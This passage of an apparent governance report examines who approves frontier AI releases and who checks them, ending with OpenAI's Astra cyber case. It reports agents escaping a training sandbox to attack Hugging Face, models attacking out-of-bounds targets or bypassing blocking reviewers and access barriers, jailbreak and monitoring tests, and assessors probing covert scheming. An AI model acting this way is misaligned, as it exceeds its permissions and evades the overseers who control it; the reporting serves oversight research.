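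The leadership also chooses the SAG's chair and appoints its members, who serve for one year and may be reappointed. If the members disagree, the chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the official advice could favour a release that most members oppose. A member who wants another term also has a reason to avoid arguing too often with the leadership.

The SAG has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That decision matters because a model outside the framework does not need a Capabilities Report.

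OpenAI's arrangement is clearer than Anthropic's in one respect. Appendix B states that the decision does not belong to a committee, so the chief executive cannot tell the board that it did. But the option to designate someone else makes the decision-maker harder to identify. The framework does not commit OpenAI to naming the designee or saying whether it uses one designee for everything or a different one for each model.

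OpenAI's chief executive also has more control over the rules than Anthropic's does. When staff propose a change to the Preparedness Framework, the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive or the designee decides, as in the ordinary process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO can only propose changes, which the board must approve. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore approve a new definition of an inconvenient threshold unless the board intervened.

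#### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI announced measures that include a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before its release. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework gives all final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, so that person is the default signatory for models the framework covers.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only staff use it. OpenAI also applies the framework to a version of a model partway through development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Someone must therefore judge how dangerous the model is likely to be before OpenAI can decide whether a formal judgement is required.

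OpenAI's September guidelines for training instead give a veto to each senior leader who reviews a run. If the head of security vetoed a run that the chief executive wanted to continue, the veto would prevail under the guidelines, but Appendix B gives all final decisions to the chief executive. OpenAI will have to settle which takes priority when it turns the guidelines into binding rules.

In an emergency, lower-ranking staff can stop a model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams receive the most serious alerts and apply the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November measures, adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs,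 OpenAI can also stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

It makes sense to let junior staff stop a model but require an executive to release one, because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, while a release may be impossible to undo. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the instruction. OpenAI's August target was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If it met that target and the teams then used their full 30 minutes, a model could keep working for about an hour before anyone stopped it. The research team also has an interest in the run continuing, and OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree.

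#### Responsibility on paper

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and the framework assigns responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law for covered models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

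A regulator can learn from this which company to write to, but not who decided to release a model. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B for how it makes deployment decisions, and under that appendix the chief executive or a designee decides for the whole group. The Irish directors could therefore have to oversee a risk that someone in another company has already accepted. How much they could do about it depends on whether they can keep a model out of the EU after the chief executive has approved it, which OpenAI does not address in the document.

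Several senior people can propose changes to this second framework, including the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the Head of Preparedness. The May 2026 text still lists the last of these roles. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The company's lawyers decide which changes are needed and oversee them. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval.

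#### The promised new Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The chief executive has had the final say since that first version, and OpenAI did not mention this among its planned changes.

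OpenAI was still using its existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical. Four weeks later, it said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. The newest posts on its *Safety* page in early November covered a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. These announcements show no sign of a replacement, so Appendix B of the April 2025 version remains the best guide to who decides.

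In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It has since applied the Critical label under the old text, which was written for a time when its hardest decisions were about release rather than training.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function

Google DeepMind discloses less about who decides. Before it releases a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds, an "appropriate governance function" must find the safety case adequate. Version 3.1 of its framework does not identify this body, its members or the executive who leads it.

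An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific, giving three examples of bodies that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Two months later the company said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

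Outsiders could therefore name several likely participants in 2025, but they could not tell which council had approved a particular model, because the framework allowed any of them to approve one, alone or together. They also could not tell whether a council's refusal was final or whether a head of product or Google's chief executive could overrule it.

Google's technical reports on its Gemini models explain more about the evidence behind a release decision than about the decision itself. A team outside model development runs some of the safety tests that inform a release, and keeps its test questions from the developers so that they cannot train the model to pass. This is a strength because the people who want to release the model have less influence over the results, but it does not make anyone answerable for what the company does with those results.

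Google DeepMind may have kept the wording vague because Google reorganises its teams often, and a framework that named a council would need a new version each time the council changed. Google DeepMind could instead name the council and its chair in the report it publishes with each model.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The 2025 frameworks of four other developers mostly name posts or groups to make the decision. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, have the final say. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, and must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

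Amazon's evaluators report a crossed threshold to the senior vice president of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then have to approve the safeguards before deployment. The senior vice president has an interest in releasing the team's model, so it matters whether the other two can insist on a delay, and Amazon does not say that either can.

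Meta assigns the decision to senior decision-makers, who consider the findings of internal and external experts. It does not give their titles, so an outsider would not know which senior staff made the decision.

xAI uses the language of personal responsibility most directly. It said that it intended to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one type of risk, such as the risk from weapons of mass destruction. But responsibility for reducing a risk is different from authority to stop a model. Unless xAI also gives its risk owners that authority, it could blame them for a release that they opposed.

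All four companies pass METR's generous test for accountability provisions. The table compares the arrangements more closely.

| Company | Who decides | Named person? | Power to stop a model | Reporting line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO together | Policy names the posts; Anthropic announced the RSO's name separately | Yes, though the policy does not cover disagreement between the two | They inform the board and the trust; policy does not give the RSO a superior |
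| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee, after advice from the SAG | Framework names the post, but a designee may be unknown to the public | Yes, subject to reversal by the board | Board and its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | No | Yes, by rejecting a safety case before external deployment | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or delegates | No, only a group of posts | Yes | Board oversight |
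| Amazon | Senior leaders | No, only the posts that receive test results | Yes, by refusing to approve safeguards | Not specified |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | No | Yes | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified; planned risk owners for each type of risk | No | Not specified for risk owners | Not specified |

### One accountable person or a committee

When one person decides, everyone knows whom to question. But no single person understands virology, computer security and the behaviour of misaligned models equally well, and one person can be tired, overconfident or too attached to a project. A committee knows more and is more likely to catch a mistake, but each member can later point out that the others agreed, which can make it harder to hold any one of them responsible.

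How much a committee helps depends on its voting rule. Suppose each reviewer has a 70 percent chance of spotting a serious problem in a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and that the reviewers judge independently.

| Rule | Chance of approving the dangerous model | Chance of blocking the safe model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
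| Two reviewers must both approve | 9% | 19% |
| Three reviewers decide by majority | about 22% | about 3% |
| Any one of three reviewers can veto | about 3% | about 27% |

Dangerous models get through far more often under a majority vote than under a veto, because the majority can overrule a lone objector who may be the only person with the relevant expertise. A veto stops most of these models but also blocks many safe ones, so companies under commercial pressure tend to dislike it. OpenAI's SAG has neither a binding vote nor a veto. If the chief executive ignores its advice, the first row of the table applies to OpenAI.

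Anthropic's two approvals resemble the second row if either person can refuse. But the 9 percent figure applies only if their mistakes are independent, and the chief executive and the RSO read the same report, work closely together and may both own large stakes in the company. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of approving the dangerous model would rise back to 30 percent.

Committees can also make their members less careful. If three reviewers each rely on the others to read the difficult parts, and each therefore spots only a third of the problems, the chance that all three miss one is about 30 percent:

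(2/3)^3 ≈ 0.30

Even if each member had a veto, this committee would do no better than one careful reviewer, and it would be harder to blame anyone for the result.

A company can get most of the benefits of both individual and committee decision-making by giving the decision to one named person and requiring a committee to put its advice in writing first. The committee is then accountable for its advice, and the decision-maker is accountable for following or rejecting it. OpenAI's arrangement is fairly close to this. It keeps a record of its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions. Outsiders would most need to know who decided when the chief executive has gone against the group's advice, but OpenAI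 does not promise to tell the public when this happens.

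## Who checks the people who decide

When OpenAI's chief executive rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve a Risk Report that colleagues have criticised, other people may still be able to intervene. They include directors, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), employees and outside evaluators. Some hear of a decision in time to stop it, while others can only comment afterwards.

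### Boards

Anthropic usually notifies its directors of a decision about a Risk Report, and needs their approval only when marginal risk plays a major role. The difference matters most when directors are undecided, because their indecision delays a release only if the company needs their approval. Otherwise the release goes ahead, and reversing it later means taking a model away from customers who already use it. Williams and Freund propose that the board sign off on models above a certain capability, which would change this default.

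Anthropic's board has a say over changes to the policy and receives quarterly updates on suspected violations. Like most boards, it can dismiss the chief executive, who is also a board member. Dismissal is a drastic response to a single doubtful threshold determination, so directors are unlikely to use it unless they have lost confidence in the chief executive more generally.

OpenAI has one board for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and another for the business, which the Foundation controls. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor, as chair and the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release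 until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

This power is broader than any that Anthropic's policy gives its board, because the committee can act on its own view of the danger. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. A confidential veto can still influence executives, who may not propose a release that they expect the committee to refuse, but outsiders cannot judge how well the committee does its job.

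*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, questions how independent the directors are. It counts 11 people on the Foundation's board, and all but two, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of the business. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the California agreement's deadline for adding another director who is not on the business's board. The other nine must put a charitable mission first as Foundation directors while also looking after a company that has investors.

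The California agreement also requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources, and campaigners have questioned whether the Foundation does so. Part-time directors without their own staff get most of their information about a model from the executives they oversee.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a trust with five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Through a special class of shares, they can choose and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. They used this power to appoint Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

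The trustees elect their own successors, so Anthropic's executives cannot simply replace a trustee who opposes them. This also means that nobody outside the trust regularly judges the trustees' work. Shareholders can still change the arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees.

The trustees' power over board seats is considerable but slow to take effect. To stop a release this way, they would have to appoint directors who share their view, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. The trust can block a decision directly only when a Risk Report needs its approval because of marginal risk.

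The trust's five trustees cannot check a virology evaluation themselves, but version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, now lets the trust require an external review of a whole Risk Report or of particular sections. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval before appointing external reviewers, and must brief it regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

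The new powers have limits. Anthropic still selects the reviewers for the trust to approve, so the trustees can reject a friendly candidate but cannot appoint a tougher one. The review they request may be private, so the public might never learn that the trustees had doubts. Even if a reviewer finds that the executives were wrong, the policy does not require Anthropic to change its decision.

### What employees can see and report

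Employees often know about a problem before any director does. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted copy for the rest. Anthropic said that some evidence had become too sensitive to share throughout a growing company.

Two hundred readers still make it hard for executives to publish a misleading summary without someone noticing. But the policy does not specify who chooses them. Readers from the teams that built the model would know the subject best, but they may also be the most eager to see the model released. The promise covers final reports, so employees who did not comment in the earlier internal round may not read the full evidence until after the decision.

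Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They do not have to go through the RSO, and if the report is about the RSO, the recipients include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person from retaliation. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board at once and may also tell the public.

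The quarterly updates to the board also cover reports that the company did not substantiate. This rule is useful because managers could otherwise keep a complaint from the board by finding it unsubstantiated. But the directors might not hear of a wrongly dismissed complaint for three months, and Anthropic could release one or two models in that time at its autumn 2026 pace.

OpenAI directs employees who suspect a violation of its Preparedness Framework to its Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline. Employees can also request summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but these are less useful than a full report for finding flaws in the evidence.

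Former employees can be important critics because the company no longer controls their careers. Anthropic promises that non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of a company, will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a term exists. In May 2024, after Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign such terms, OpenAI removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. Neither policy lets people publish confidential evidence, so a former employee may be free to call a decision reckless but unable to show why. Whistleblower laws add some protection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made the question of who may speak to outsiders more pressing.

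### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has to seek an external review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models (those past the automated-research threshold) and its public version omits important information. Williams and Freund criticised this condition as narrow in March 2026, when it was still far from being met.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the rule appears to apply to its next Risk Report, due by about February 2027. This is open to some dispute because the rule concerns models that cross the threshold, while the announcement relied on Anthropic's overall pace and on models it had yet to build. The RSO, who interprets the policy, could therefore still find that no existing model is highly capable, though the trust could order a review anyway.

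Under the policy, reviewers assess the report's reasoning, identify claims they disagree with, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the comments may appear more than five weeks after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

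#### METR's reviews

Anthropic used outside reviewers before the rule applied. METR reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

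On 5 November METR published its review of the automated-research section of the August report. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. An outside reviewer had thus publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's decision. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have made a denial harder to defend, but the timing alone does not show that they changed Anthropic's mind.

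The review came 16 weeks after the date it applied to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during those weeks and Mythos 5.2 four days after the review. A review on this schedule comes too late to correct the determination it examines, though it can correct the next one.

Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting the evidence without saying so, but outsiders still cannot check whether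 METR interpreted it correctly.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

Because readers cannot check the evidence, they need good reason to trust the reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

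Anthropic bars reviewers if they, or anyone above them in their organisation's chain of command, have financial or close personal ties to the company. Close personal ties include relatives, partners and housemates, but not ordinary friends. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but few organisations outside those companies have both the necessary expertise and no ties to them.

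Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the state. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, though doing so after an unfavourable review would attract attention. But METR's November reviews count against the broader charge that such an arrangement is worthless, since METR contradicted Anthropic on an important question.

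### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that this is too late. This is because some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. In the post's main example, OpenAI's agents escaped a training sandbox and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, long before anyone could have tested a finished model.

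Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* reported that ten days later the company published four areas of study and seven principles for assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

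| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within agreed access; a separate study of OpenAI's monitors is planned |
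| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

#### Publication

In June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The November terms give assessors more freedom. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

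Employees' statements are harder to use, because Apollo may publish information from a conversation with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and half-remembered remarks, but it could also keep an engineer's warning that monitors often fail out of a report. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

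Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the strictest limit. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones where embedded assessors have the greatest advantage over ordinary testers. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, which gives it a source of information that management does not control.

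#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it takes the dispute to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The assessors cannot compel OpenAI to cooperate, so their main leverage is the prospect of such a report.

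Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders will see secret models, but a company could misuse it to keep out a known critic. OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods and for assessors to disclose conflicts.

The four organisations differ in how closely their interests align with OpenAI's. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence. Its work may well make models safer, but it offers outsiders less of a check on OpenAI's decisions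 than the other three assessments do.

#### How far the access goes

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule is likely to deter the employees who most want to speak privately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

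By 4 December the scope of the assignment was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The original plan also covered evaluations and internal use. If OpenAI keeps to the narrower scope, Apollo may be unable to conclude anything about whether models work against their developer. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had stressed its right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and it used that right within three weeks of the announcement.

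### Whether the procedure was followed and whether the decision was right

A company can follow every step of its framework and still misjudge a model. Suppose it places a model below the threshold for novel biological weapons because the model's original ideas are weak. A reviewer of procedure would check that every step of the approval process took place. Judging whether that reason is good enough is a separate and far harder task.

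About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic says the review does not cover "substantive outcomes", and it does not promise in the policy to publish the result. The channel for reporting noncompliance has a similar limit, since an employee who thinks a determination followed the procedure but reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report.

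| Check | When it usually takes place | Strongest available action | What it mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's board | After the decision, except in marginal-risk cases | Refuse approval in those cases; dismiss the chief executive | Both |
| LTBT | After the decision, except in marginal-risk cases | Refuse approval in those cases; order a review; replace directors | The decision |
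| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Before or after the decision | Halt a release | The decision |
| Noncompliance reports at Anthropic | At any time | Start an investigation | Procedure |
| Annual third-party review at Anthropic | Up to a year later | Report breaches | Procedure |
| External review of a Risk Report | After the decision | Publish a disagreement | The decision |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | During training and internal use | Publish findings; appeal to the committee | The evidence behind the decision |

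Procedural checks take less work and leave less room for dispute, because a signature is either there or missing. Other checks also depend on them, since a board can question a decision only if it receives the report. But the two kinds of check overlap. To tell whether Anthropic sought an external review when it had to, a procedural reviewer must decide whether the public report left out important information, which requires understanding the risk.

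### The case for internal audit

The checks described so far rely on directors, who have authority but little time, or on outside experts, who depend on the company for access. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes adding permanent staff who examine how the company manages risk and report directly to the board.

Schuett borrows the design from other industries, where companies often divide risk management into three lines. At an AI developer, the researchers who build and test a model would be the first line and would manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists would be the second, supporting and challenging the researchers while answering to management. Internal auditors would be the third line, independent of management, and would tell the board whether the other two were doing their jobs. They could also receive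 complaints from whistleblowers who do not trust their managers.

Unlike a director reading a Risk Report, an auditor can look at what the report leaves out. Suppose that a careful reader would notice 60 percent of the serious flaws in a company's risk assessments, at best, because the other 40 percent lie in records that the reports do not mention. If each reader independently has a 50 percent chance of spotting a visible flaw, the share of all flaws that *n* readers find is

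0.6 × (1 − 0.5^*n*)

One reader finds 30 percent, two find 45 percent, and four find about 56 percent, but no number of readers will find more than 60 percent. An auditor who can open the test logs and question the testers might find the rest.

Adding reviewers also takes time. If the four readers each took a week, one after another, they would use four of the seven weeks between two of Anthropic's autumn releases. The company could let them work at the same time, or reserve the full process for models near a threshold. Each added reader could also leak secrets, which is partly why Anthropic restricted its unredacted reports.

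Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that senior management can capture it. Auditors are employees, and a chief executive who sets their budget or decides their promotions can make them cautious. The board would therefore have to control their appointment, pay and dismissal. Even then, the auditors could help only if they could recognise poor risk management. They could easily find out that a team had skipped a test, but judging whether the test was any good would take much the same scarce expertise as designing it.

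## The Astra models: decisions at OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. It released its model Astra to the public within four weeks of suspecting that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It published unusually detailed evidence about the model, but much less about who made the decisions.

### From first warning to release

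On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, which broadly means the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, encrypted weights and restricted network access. Work that met them continued, and OpenAI began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent.

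Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI made a stronger promise, to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it met this condition by announcing new controls the same day, or that the promise did not yet apply because it had only failed to rule out a Critical capability. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI was still strengthening and testing its protections weeks later.

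On 18 August OpenAI disclosed its best-known pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The journalist Seetharaman reported that the company stopped after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

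OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in one post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The held-back runs were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had resumed work on Astra's successors before publicly rating Astra itself. Outsiders learned of the restart only afterwards.

OpenAI then released the model publicly on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" and said people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

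### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, gives the fullest account of the tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

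OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model until then. During the test, it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence came from long attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or direction, and it could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

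Irregular, an outside security company, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This makes the Critical rating debatable, because one way to meet the threshold is to exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts had shown success against a browser and an operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two targets were not many and that Irregular's results were conclusive. OpenAI accepted the label and the extra duties that came with it. That counts in favour of how it judged the capability, even though a reputation for having built such a powerful model may be good marketing.

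### What the safeguard figures measure

Before release, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It considered both that a malicious user might get Astra's help with an attack and that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. The table shows some of the evidence.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
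| Cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% | 59% | Share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that the model refused, without the additional filters OpenAI uses in its products |
| Out-of-bounds attacks | 0% | About 56% | Share of runs on very hard hacking tasks in which the model attacked planted systems outside its task, without cyber safeguards |
| Blocked commands | 0% | 5% | Share of runs in which the model tried to get around an AI reviewer that had blocked its command |
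| Other barriers | 19% | 64% | Share of runs in which the model tried to get around a barrier such as an "access denied" message |
| Serious misbehaviour | 34 flags | 73 flags | Number of flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on the work of OpenAI's staff |
| Control of written reasoning | 60.9% | 16.1% | Share of medium-length reasoning texts in which the model obeyed an instruction about how to write them; a low figure is better for monitoring |

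#### Malicious users

The 91.5 percent figure comes from a test of unusually hard prompts, which AI systems wrote to get past earlier OpenAI models, so it does not show how often Astra refuses ordinary prohibited requests. Sol was bound to do badly because the attacks were aimed at models like it. OpenAI made the test somewhat fairer to Sol by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra.

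Even a high refusal rate leaves room for a persistent attacker. If someone tried ten such prompts and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would work against Astra is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. For Sol it would be more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's filters would stop some of the prompts that got past the model. The calculation shows why the filters matter, and why 91.5 percent alone could not justify the release.

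OpenAI therefore tested the model and filters together. Its own red-teamers, who could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required a jailbreak to unlock prohibited help without making the model much less capable.

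OpenAI also limited access. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a demonstration attack on a known kind of flaw under standard safeguards, and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security professionals. Much of the protection therefore depends on whether OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers and stop criminals from taking over a defender's account.

#### Unauthorised actions

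To test for out-of-bounds attacks, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target in the surrounding computer systems. A model that kept failing at its assigned problem could cheat by attacking the planted target. Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs according to the system card, and in 59.6 percent when OpenAI later repeated the test. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs.

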